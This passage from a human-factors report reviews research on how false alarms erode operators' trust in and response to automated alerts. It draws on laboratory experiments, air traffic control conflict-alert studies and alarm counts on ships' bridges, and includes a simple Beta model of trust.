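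A follow-up from the same laboratory weakens the original finding. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) ran much the same task online and analysed data from 80 people. This time participants answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answers. Trust stayed level in both groups. How often people switched to the aid's answer did depend on its reliability, rising slightly as the aid improved and falling slightly as it deteriorated, though neither trend was significant on its own.

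The claim that trust cannot recover from a bad start rests largely on one experiment, and a close variant of that experiment did not reproduce the result. The point about feedback is better supported. Pareek et al. (2024) make the same point about AI systems in general, arguing that better accuracy can restore trust only if users can detect the improvement, and that even then trust often does not fully recover. People who are less skilled at a task than the system may not be able to tell that it has improved.

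### A simple model of trust over time

A Beta model treats trust as an estimate that the operator revises after every alarm. It keeps two running totals, *a* for evidence that the system works and *b* for evidence that it doesn't, and calculates trust as

trust = a / (a + b)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. In the simplest version, each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*.

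Failures seem to affect most people's trust more than successes do, so trust falls faster than it recovers. This is how Rittenberg and colleagues interpret earlier research, including Sanchez's work and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people worked through 40 trials with automation of differing reliability. They made their own judgement, saw the automation's recommendation, then gave a final answer. Their trust afterwards depended on both the automation's reliability and their prior inclination to trust automation. A Beta model can represent that inclination with its starting values, and the greater effect of failures with a larger addition to *b*.

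In this example with invented values, an officer starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, so her trust is 0.75. Each true alarm adds 1 to *a*, and each false alarm adds 3 to *b*. She hears 20 alarms, 17 true and 3 false. The table shows her trust when the false alarms come first and when they come last.

| Alarms heard | Trust, false alarms first | Trust, false alarms last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
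| 1 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 18 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 19 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Both columns end at 20/30, or 0.67, because the order of the alarms doesn't change the totals. That is lower than the 85% of alarms that were true, so the officer somewhat under-trusts the system either way. But the first false alarm lowers her trust by 0.32 when it comes at the start and by only 0.12 when it comes after 17 true ones, because by then she has more evidence that the system is reliable.

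This is the reverse of what Wickens and Xu predict. The model leaves out surprise, so a long faultless run can only protect trust. It also leaves out forgetting, which one can add by shrinking both totals by a tenth before each new alarm, so that older experience counts for less. The officer's final trust is then 0.85 if the false alarms came first and 0.44 if they came last. Operators who forget in this way would produce the results that Sanchez and Mesters found, where late errors look worse when trust is measured at the end.

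Both versions assume that the officer listens to all 20 alarms. Suppose she switches the system off as soon as her trust drops below 0.4. In the original version, two false alarms at the start lower her trust to 3/10, or 0.30, and she switches it off. Her trust stays at 0.30 because she never hears the 17 true alarms that would have brought it back to 0.67. Just two true alarms would have raised it to 5/12, or 0.42, which is above her limit. If the false alarms come last, her trust never gets near the limit. With forgetting included, two false alarms at the start still lower her trust to 0.27, so she switches the system off at the second alarm, even though she would have ended with the highest trust of all if she had kept listening.

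The order of errors matters even if an officer gives early and late errors equal weight, because once she stops using the system, she no longer sees how it performs.

Bad luck alone should rarely cause this. If the three false alarms fall at random among the 20, the officer's trust drops below 0.4 at some point in about 5% of the possible orders. The drop becomes likely when something concentrates the errors at the start, such as alarm limits that nobody has yet adjusted to the ship.

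The model applies less well to an alarm that is nearly always false. If only 2% of alarms are true, the officer will switch the system off in almost any order of true and false alarms, and her low trust will be well calibrated by the usual standard. Early errors are a distinct problem for systems that work well overall but perform badly at first.

### How disuse prevents recovery

Switching the system off is the most extreme form of disuse, and it teaches the operator the least about the system. An officer who mutes the sound can still see the symbols on the screen, but she learns only from those she notices. One who hears the alarms but doesn't investigate them learns even less, because she can't tell a true alarm from a false one unless the danger becomes obvious in some other way. If she assumes they are all false, each new alarm may confirm her opinion of the system. Checking every alarm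 by hand takes time, but it at least shows her whether the system has improved.

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Ebinger's drivers could see how the car was driving whether or not they trusted it, and their trust recovered within minutes. In the first Dalhousie experiment, people had to make an effort to check whether the aid was right, and their trust kept falling. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A proper test would give people the same early errors, let some of them switch the system off, and show half of that group the advice it would have given.

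At sea, even an officer who pays attention to every alarm gets poor evidence of whether the alarms are correct. If she turns in response to a warning and the other ship passes clear, she doesn't find out whether it would have passed clear anyway. A false alarm is easier to recognise, because she can hold her course and see the other ship pass clear. She therefore has more trouble counting the true alarms, which could restore her trust, than the false ones that lowered it.

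More evidence may not restore trust either. Some of Sanchez's participants kept looking outside after the early false alarms. They could see for half an hour that every alarm was now true, but most of them went on looking. A separate group of 20 young men with experience of driving farm machinery were even warier. Even when almost all the system's errors were misses, and its alarms could be trusted, at least 70% of them continued to check the alarms throughout the hour. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to equipment that seldom errs unless it is broken, so they may have taken any error as a sign of permanent damage. If so, half an hour without a fault would be weak evidence that the system was working again. Farmers also know how costly a collision is in the middle of a harvest.

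## What operators do when they expect a false alarm

An operator who expects the next alarm to be false still has to decide what to do when it sounds. Each of her four options has a drawback.

- She can ignore the alarm, which takes no time but wastes the warning if the alarm is true.
- She can answer late. She may still avoid the danger, but with less room. When two ships close at 17 knots, each minute of delay uses up more than a quarter of a mile.
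- She can check the alarm against the raw data, which on a ship means the radar picture and the view from the window. This catches the true alarms but takes time from other work.
- She can switch the system off. That ends the interruptions, but it also removes later warnings that she might have wanted, for example when fog comes down.

### When it is rational to ignore an alarm

Suppose first that the operator can only respond or ignore. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, c the cost of a needless response and L the loss from leaving a true alarm unanswered. Responding costs c whenever the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Ignoring costs L whenever the alarm is true, so its expected cost is pL. Responding is the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

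p > c / (c + L)

The alarm calculated earlier, for a good detector and a rare danger, is true 2% of the time. If L is 20 times c, the threshold for responding is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the operator should ignore the alarm. Over 100 such alarms, the total loss is 40c if she ignores them all and 98c if she answers them all. If L is 100 times c, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, so she should respond. The loss from ignoring all 100 alarms rises to 200c, while the loss from answering them stays at 98c. The two losses are equal when L is 49 times c.

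The rule does not require a turn at every alarm, even though a collision is far worse than 49 needless turns, because L is only the extra loss from not responding to this alarm. An officer who ignores an alarm may still see the other ship in time. If she would notice the danger unaided with probability q, the loss falls from L to (1 − q)L. With L at 100 times c and q at 60%, the loss is 40c, the threshold rises to 2.4%, and it is rational again to ignore an alarm that has a 2% chance of being real.

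If an operator can make a check that always reveals whether an alarm is true, and the check causes a loss of k, checking is the best choice when k is smaller than both pL and (1 − p)c. For the 2% alarm with L at 20 times c, ignoring the alarm causes an average loss of 0.4c, so a check is worthwhile if k is smaller than that. When c is the loss from a change of course, the loss from a glance out of the window is well below 0.4c.

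### How often people respond

In the book *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz studied how false alarms affected people's fear of a coming shock and what they did to protect themselves. In one set-up, successive warnings gave them three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. An operator with other work to do has more reason to wait or not respond at all.

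Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, also describes 138 students. It reports that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

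Probability matching is a poor strategy for an operator who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and she answers 75% of them at random, she makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Answering every alarm would make her right 75% of the time. If only 25% are true and she answers 25%, she leaves three-quarters of the true alarms unanswered and still wastes time on false ones.

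Manzey and colleagues found less matching when they looked at individuals. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. The students learned their group's percentage from a practice session and then saw the exact figures. They could not check whether an alarm was true. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so c and L were equal and the threshold for responding was 50%.

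When 70% or 90% of the alarms were true, the students answered almost all of them. When 10% were true, they answered about 16% by the second half of the experiment. At the lower levels, individual students responded quite differently from one another, although their averages looked like probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who answered only some were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded.

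Almost half of this group therefore showed an extreme cry-wolf effect, which was the right response under the experiment's scoring, or at least didn't lower their scores. The same behaviour would be dangerous where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. For such settings, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, so that they don't have to decide themselves.

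### Checking every alarm

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where 80 students could check the alarms. They could open an image of the container that showed for certain whether the product was faulty, but checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order supplies. The students checked most alarms even when 90% were false, and none of them ignored nearly all of the alarms. At that level, 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check mainly when they were most uncertain, with around 50% of alarms false.

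The students were more willing to risk a needless response than a miss, although the scoring penalised both errors equally. When 90% of alarms were true, many responded without checking and accepted a one-in-ten risk that the response was needless. When 10% were true, few accepted a one-in-ten risk of a miss by ignoring an alarm without checking it.

The price was slower work on the other task. In the groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students completed about 61 orders per session, against 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, but the scoring suggests that it was at worst a mild error. Fourteen orders were worth 21 points. From the alarm system's hit and false-alarm rates, one can work out that each session in the 10% group contained about four true alarms. Catching one instead of ignoring it improved the score by four points, so checking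 gained about 17 points and roughly broke even. In the 50% group, with about 27 true alarms, it paid very well. (This assumes that checking cost all three groups the same number of orders.)

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and its 60 participants checked only slightly less. The fourth returned to the shorter check but gave its 60 participants another task, and they behaved more like the people who could not check at all. The 10% group ignored most alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. The heavier overall workload therefore brought back the cry-wolf effect, although the longer check had not.

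The time spent checking alerts on a ship adds up quickly. Suppose an officer hears 60 collision alerts in a four-hour watch and spends 30 seconds checking each. That takes 30 minutes, an eighth of her watch. If 2% of the alerts are true, she spends an average of 25 minutes on checks for each true one. The alerts can also come close together. If 20 of them come during half an hour in a strait, she spends 10 of those 30 minutes checking them, just when she most needs to look out for ships that have not set off an alarm.

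### Answering late

People may respond slowly to alarms long before they start to ignore them. Manzey and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured the delay more closely. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went outside its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40. The researchers told the students which kind of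 error to expect.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students with no aid noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so the false-alarm-prone aid made people slower than having no aid, even though it caught every failure. Students using it agreed with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge before they answered.

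A single false alarm can cause a delay too, if it comes first. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 drivers in a motorway simulator. It alerted them to an ambulance or police car coming up behind, about 18 seconds before it would pass. Each driver had three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds at the next, true alert, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true.

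By the third alert, which was true for everyone, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, and the difference between the groups had disappeared. One true alert seems to have undone most of the damage. These drivers could easily tell that the alert was true because an ambulance appeared in the mirror, but a ship's officer may get dozens of false alarms before her first true one.

### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

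In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alarms reduced students' reliance on the aid as well as their compliance, while misses reduced only reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid even before any alarm or failure had occurred. They also steered worse than students with no aid. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. These students' aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent and could have given the joystick their full attention.

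Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent alarms may disrupt concentration. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is bad in general, whatever kind of error it makes. Or they may check the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster. Some evidence from eye movements suggests that people do watch the raw data more. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the system's gauges and away from their other tasks, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

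Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. When the alarm system showed a green light, people's responses depended on how often green lights were wrong, and the number of false alarms made no clear difference. But Manzey and colleagues recorded whether people intervened or opened the image, which takes a deliberate decision. The other team measured steering error, which can also reveal a quick glance at a gauge. An officer might never question a silent radar but still look at it more often than she needs to, and so look outside less.

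Student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe did better with an alert that made more false alarms, but this doesn't seem to contradict the findings above, because that alert also missed fewer conflicts. Twelve pilots used an alert that made ten false alarms and ten misses in 80 encounters, and twelve others used one that made 16 false alarms and four misses. The second group was much better at telling conflicts from safe encounters (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89), and its error on the flying task was about 11% lower.

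But the share of alerts that were true fell only from 78% to 72%, because the second system also caught more conflicts, leaving pilots with six fewer misses to guard against. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, only 56% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were true.

The pilots' compliance also fell only partly. Their response times did not differ overall, and they were about a second slower only in some conditions, such as when the flying task was easy. Wickens and Colcombe think waiting may even have helped, since a conflict becomes easier to judge as it develops, but they could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. They warn against extending their result to systems where well under half of the alerts are true, as is likely for many collision alarms at sea.

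### Road-hazard warnings that made no difference

An alarm can also fail to help when most of its warnings are true. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to report hazards as fast as they could. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and beeps warned of it in 80% of the clips. The 46 drivers responded faster when they heard the beeps, even if the beeps came a tenth of a second late. Beeps that came half a second before the hazard, the earliest tested, cut response times by about 0.4 seconds.

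In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, so the beeps could be false alarms. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time for another. Neither group, 48 drivers in all, detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them.

At 50%, ignoring the beeps was the right choice, because half of the clips contained a hazard anyway and a beep carried no information. At 80%, a beep did carry information, but the drivers got no benefit from it. Song and Wolfe point out that their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms, whereas several earlier studies in which drivers tolerated false alarms had used eight or fewer.

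A warning may not have to be almost perfect to be useful. The drivers were watching clips of one to five seconds with nothing else to do, and they located about 93% of the hazards, which left little room for improvement. A warning is more useful to someone who is looking elsewhere, like the officer bent over her chart. The first experiment may exaggerate the benefit of the beeps, because drivers knew that every clip contained a hazard and could respond to a beep before they were sure what they had seen.

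### Confidence in one's own skill

An operator decides whether to use an aid partly by comparing it with her own skill. On one common account, she works by hand when her confidence in that skill exceeds her trust in the system, and uses the system otherwise. Drnec and colleagues list self-confidence among the usual causes of disuse. It could matter a great deal for experienced officers, who have years of evidence about their own judgement and perhaps a few weeks' about a new alarm.

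Wiczorek and Meyer tested this account with 80 students, who sorted products first by eye and then with an aid. Their unaided sensitivity was about 1.8. Half of them got an aid that was better than they were (sensitivity 2.6), and half got one that was worse (1.05). Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

| Aid | Feedback during the task | Sensitivity of person and aid together |
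|---|---|---|
| Better than the person (2.6) | No | 2.0 |
| Better than the person (2.6) | Yes | 2.5 |
| Worse than the person (1.05) | No | 1.6 |
| Worse than the person (1.05) | Yes | 1.6 |

Without feedback, people used the good aid so little that they did not do significantly better than they had alone. With feedback, they performed close to the aid's level. With the poor aid, they did worse than they had alone because they followed some of its advice when they should have followed none, and feedback did not stop this.

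On average, the students rated their confidence in themselves at 3.5 on a five-point scale and their trust in the good aid at 3.4, although the aid was clearly better than they were. The more confident students did not use the aid less, however, and trust after the training session predicted reliance only weakly, with a correlation of 0.31. Wiczorek and Meyer now doubt that overconfidence is the main cause of disuse. They suggest that people treat the task as teamwork and feel that they should contribute something themselves while also giving their partner some say, regardless of which is better.

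The experiment is weak evidence about ships' officers. The students had all practised the same new task for a few minutes, so differences in their confidence could reflect little difference in skill. The farm-machinery drivers in Sanchez's simulator had relevant experience and were warier of the alarms, but self-confidence may not have been the reason.

Officers are justified in having some confidence in their own judgment. Wiczorek and Meyer argue that a person and an aid should share a decision only when they use different information or judge it differently. Officers often do have different information, such as a ferry's usual route.

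In the decision rule, her self-confidence is her estimate of q, the chance that she would notice a danger without the alarm. Suppose that L is 100 times c and that she believes she would notice 90% of dangers herself. She then responds only if the chance that an alarm is true is above about 9%, so she ignores an alarm that is true 2% of the time. If she would really notice only 40% of dangers, the correct threshold is 1.6%, and she should have responded to that alarm.

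She has few chances to discover such a mistake, because real dangers are rare, and when she overlooks one, the other ship may turn away before she knows that anything was wrong. Her chance of noticing a danger also varies, and is lowest when she is tired or busy. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, extra work led people to start ignoring alarms again.

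## Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get many false collision warnings, and radar and radio recordings show how they responded. These recordings offer a check on laboratory results, such as Wickens and Colcombe's finding that false alerts reduced student pilots' compliance. Records from control centres do not show a similar effect of false alerts on controllers' responses to true ones.

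### How a conflict alert works

Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically at cruising height. Two aircraft lose separation when they are closer than both minimums. This breaks the rules, but the aircraft are usually still far from colliding. A conflict alert warns the controller that a loss of separation is coming.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied conflict alerts for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. Their report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, describes how the software generates an alert. The software projects each aircraft's position forward up to a fixed limit, the look-ahead time. It calculates the distance between two aircraft at each projected position and gives an alert if any distance is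 at or below the minimum. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, the American en-route system, which handles aircraft between airports, used only present speed and heading and looked two to three minutes ahead. When it gave an alert, the labels beside both aircraft flashed on the radar screen.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight towards each other at 480 knots each, closing at 16 miles a minute. With a look-ahead time of two minutes and a minimum separation of 5 miles, the alert comes when they are 37 miles apart. Twelve seconds later, one of them makes a planned turn of 20 degrees. They will now pass nearly 6 miles apart, so the alert was false, for the same reason as the ferry alarm in the strait.

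A shorter look-ahead time would have avoided this false alert, but it would make other alerts come too late. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for the controller to recognise an alert, decide what to do and radio the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond.

Conflict alerts can be true more often than collision alarms on ships, because losses of separation are much more common than collisions.

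### The comparison of five centres

Past accidents gave reason to suspect a cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 11 American accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice a conflict or low-altitude alert, or did not act on it properly.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in 495 conflict alerts from five en-route centres. They used the radar tracks recorded around each alert to judge whether it was true or false. If the tracks showed a change of trajectory, they counted it as a response. They also measured how long the response took and noted whether the aircraft lost separation. (A conference version from the same year, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives 497 alerts, 47% of them false.)

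Of the 495 alerts, 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, as they should have if false alerts taught controllers to ignore the system. Nor did they have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have gone undetected. About 270 of the alerts were true, or about 54 per centre. If controllers missed 4% of true alerts at one centre and 8% at another, the difference would be about two alerts. With only five centres, a correlation between false-alert rates and miss rates would also have to be about 0.88 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

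The comparison would also not reveal a cry-wolf effect that was equally strong at every centre. The centres may have differed in other ways, such as traffic or staffing, that hid the influence of false alerts.

### Alerts that drew no response

Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to each other in the five minutes before and after each alert. They counted anything that addressed the conflict as a response. They mostly chose the sectors and hours with the most alerts, so their sample doesn't represent an average shift.

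Controllers made no response to 62% of the 231 en-route conflict alerts, or to 44% of the 376 alerts in the airspace around airports. None of these alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft separated. Many needed no response. In the en-route alerts, 52% of the aircraft were in a special category, such as military or training flights, whose movements controllers may have arranged in advance. In a larger sample, 31% of en-route alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, too short for any response to have ended them.

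Of the 394 aircraft that received a response from controllers, 67% received it before the alert. Adding two-thirds of the answered alerts to the 62% that drew no response gives about 87%, which is Allendoerfer and colleagues' upper estimate of the share of en-route alerts that gave controllers no useful information. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), the same three researchers used the lower figure, estimating that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were unnecessary.

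These figures do not show whether controllers had stopped heeding the alerts, because the researchers treated the lack of a response as evidence that an alert was a nuisance. If a controller ignored a true alert and the aircraft stayed safely apart by luck, the alert would have been counted as a nuisance. This probably did not happen often, since there were no operational errors. Wickens and colleagues avoided the problem by judging whether an alert was true separately from how the controller responded.

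Their own measure, which relies on radar tracks, has a different gap. In the FAA study's voice recordings, about 91% of the aircraft that received a response were told about the other traffic, and only about a third were told to change course, height or speed. If a controller only warned both pilots and they passed safely, the radar tracks would not show the response.

The recordings also show that when the first response came after the alert, the median delay was long, at 78 seconds for traffic information and 88 seconds for most instructions. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed. That is plausible, but a loss of trust could cause the same delay, and the study has no comparison group with fewer false alerts.

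Allendoerfer and colleagues also doubt that the alerts help controllers much. They cite research suggesting that people do better without an automated aid that is less than 70% reliable, and note that more than 80% of the alerts were unnecessary. These figures are not directly comparable, because the research measures reliability across all the cases a system assesses, including those where it correctly gives no alert, while the 80% covers only alerts.

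Rein and colleagues combined 12 studies and estimated that an alerting aid breaks even, neither helping nor hurting performance, at a reliability of 65% (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). They also examined a longer-range conflict detector. Its reliability was above the break-even level when they counted a large number of times it had correctly given no alert, but below that level when they counted none. They found no dependable link between the share of alerts that are true and the benefit of the aid.

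### Two true alerts in eleven months

West African upper airspace had a much worse system. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (2024), Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts that the system recorded from January to November 2023. Only two were true, so 99.4% were false.

In 229 of the false alerts, there was only one aircraft. The system combined radar positions, which it received every 5 to 12 seconds, with positions that the aircraft broadcast every second. When it failed to match them, it showed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. Another 29 alerts came from misplaced tracks, with no aircraft at the reported position. In the remaining 55, two real aircraft were safely apart. Controllers helped cause some of these by closing an aircraft's flight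 record just before it left their airspace.

The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded to an alert, 19 said they analysed it before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

About a quarter of these controllers reported what looks like disuse. Their low opinion of the system was accurate, since two of its 315 alerts were true. They also had other alarms that worked properly and warned of conflicts earlier. There were no incidents, but two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers would have missed a true alert.

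The West African controllers' complaint about the number of alerts is odd, since 315 in eleven months is less than one a day. By comparison, the Atlanta en-route centre recorded 4,911 conflict alerts in 14 busy hours. Perhaps the West African alerts came in clusters. Diack and colleagues say that they often occurred in heavy traffic, when controllers have the least time to check them.

### Why controllers kept responding

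The simplest explanation for the result from the five centres is that about 55% of the alerts there were true. That is well above the share at which people in the experiment by Getty and others became slow to respond, so the controllers' behaviour is consistent with the laboratory evidence. It is also weak evidence of how crews would respond to a ship's alarm that is true 2% of the time.

A second explanation is that controllers watch the traffic themselves. Spotting conflicts is their main job, and they do it using the same radar picture as the alert. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020) attributes the missing cry-wolf effect to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with the task. Rice also worked on the five-centre study.

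If this is right, the study is weaker evidence about trust than it first appears. A controller who has already seen a conflict will deal with it promptly whether or not she trusts the alert, so she could lose all faith in the system and still show no missed or delayed responses. The finding would then mean that false alerts did little harm to safety, but not that controllers still trusted the system.

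An attentive ship's officer has some of the same protection, since she can see other ships on the radar and through the window. But she also has to navigate, and the officer bent over her chart in the strait was relying on the alarm to alert her to what she could not see. A remote supervisor may have even less protection, because she sees only what the ship's sensors send her, and if she is responsible for several ships, she cannot follow the traffic around all of them. An alert may be her first warning of danger, so ignoring it would be riskier.

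Controllers tend to act early partly because they can speak to both pilots and can mention nearby traffic without committing either to a change of course. A ship's officer commands only her own vessel, and if the COLREGs require her to hold her course and speed, she may have to wait for the other vessel to turn. An alarm can therefore sound before she has had a proper chance to act.

A third explanation is that controllers learn which alerts to expect and why. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a conversation in which a pilot asked why a normal approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller explained that the safe heights in the software were wrong for that area, but that he still had to pass on the warning. He distrusted those alerts because of a specific local fault, which gave him no reason to doubt a conflict alert somewhere else.

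A ship's officer who has used the same radar on the same route for years may know its faults equally well, but an officer who has just joined the ship does not. When a company introduces a new system for remote supervision, there may be no experienced colleague to ask.

The controller's answer also suggests that procedure strongly influences how controllers respond to alerts. FAA rules require controllers to evaluate every conflict alert without delay and take appropriate action. Supervisors and controllers worry about blame if an error follows an alert that someone has suppressed. Such duties can keep controllers responding as before even after their trust has fallen, as Chancey and Handley's account would predict. A shipping company could impose a similar duty, but an officer alone on the bridge at night would find it easier to ignore.

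### What the records leave out

Researchers can study responses only where the alert is still working. Some units have turned theirs off, according to *Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). One European approach unit switched off its short-term conflict alert because technicians could not adjust it to the separation distances used there. A South American provider silenced an alarm that sounded like a ringing telephone and would have gone off all day, but kept the visual alerts on. In the 1990s, someone at an American facility muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

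These cases show that the evidence is biased, though not how common disuse is. The worst alerts are the most likely to be abandoned, and units that have abandoned them cannot appear in studies of how controllers respond to alerts. In many places, only managers or engineers can switch off a conflict alert, so disuse may take the form of a settings change that records of controllers' behaviour would not reveal.

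The records also cannot show what happened when the alerts were new. In the West African survey, 21 of the 26 controllers had at least five years' experience. Wickens and colleagues compared centres that were already using conflict alerts, and did not follow controllers from their first day with the system. Their finding is consistent with several possibilities. False alerts may never have reduced trust, or they may have reduced it sharply at first and let it recover as controllers learned how the system behaved. Trust may also have stayed low while controllers kept responding promptly because of training and procedure.

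A better test would follow controllers through the first months of a new system and record each alert, whether it was true and how they responded. Allendoerfer and colleagues nearly had such an opportunity when they asked for data from the approach control facility in Phoenix, which was changing to a new automation system. The facility could not supply any because its technical staff were busy with the change.

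## Alarms and watchkeeping aids on ships' bridges

The evidence from ships is less direct than that from air traffic control. It consists mostly of alarm counts, surveys, interviews and accident investigations, and little of it separates collision alarms from other alarms. It does show that many officers silence or ignore alarms, and it includes some of their reasons.

### Forty million alarm events

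Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. Its study *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), the records cover more than 2,000 days, and fewer than half of the vessels met the recommended benchmark of under 30 alarms an hour. Some cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, or about 108 an hour, and the peak was 4,691 in ten minutes. The daily figure is probably an average, since that peak alone exceeds it. Crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them, and some physically bypassed the alarm circuits.

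Even 30 alarms an hour may be too many. An earlier Lloyd's Register study, Schliemann-Haug's *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2024), cites a standard for process and power plants that sets the maximum likely to be acceptable at 12 an hour per operator. Schliemann-Haug suspects that this is too optimistic for a ship, where officers have to answer alarms while manoeuvring.

Neither Lloyd's Register's summary nor MarineLink's article reports how many of the 40 million events concerned collision, but the share is probably small. In the 2024 study, the researchers could usually export engine-room alarms from a central log but had to count bridge alarms by hand, because many bridge systems were not fully connected to it. If the 2026 study used the same kind of log, most of its events came from machinery. One of its main findings, that alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods, comes from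 ships with unattended machinery spaces.

The same doubt applies to the study's most encouraging result. In a pilot project on a cruise ship, engineers cut the total number of alarms by almost half in six months without new technology, by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. These repairs would not stop an alarm like the one for the ferry, which came from a radar that was working properly.

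The pilot study is still relevant to ships' bridges if a few sources cause many of the alarms there too. Lloyd's Register calculates that dealing with the ten most frequent alarms could cut the total by nearly 40%.

### Counting alarms on the bridge

For the 2024 study, observers used pen and paper to record every bridge alarm on two passenger ships of the same design, both less than three years old. Each ship made an overnight voyage of about 160 miles between Spanish islands in calm weather.

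The first ship had 352 bridge alarms in just under 16 hours. ECDIS, the electronic chart display, gave 66 of them, the radar gave 60, and another 50 came from one of the two, though the observers could not tell which. Together these made up half of the total. The observers could not identify the source of a further fifth. Many of the ECDIS alerts concerned the ship's own route, such as an approaching waypoint, so collision alarms were probably well under half of the total.

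The second ship had only 105 alarms in about the same time. ECDIS produced 28 of them, and none of the alarms the observers identified came from the radar.

Schliemann-Haug compares these voyages with a 2004 count on three passenger ships by Motz and Baldauf. The table gives bridge alarms per hour.

| Sea area | Three ships, 2004 | First ship | Second ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 3.2 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
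| Coastal waters | 10.8 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Confined waters | 26.2 | 41.6 | 14.2 |

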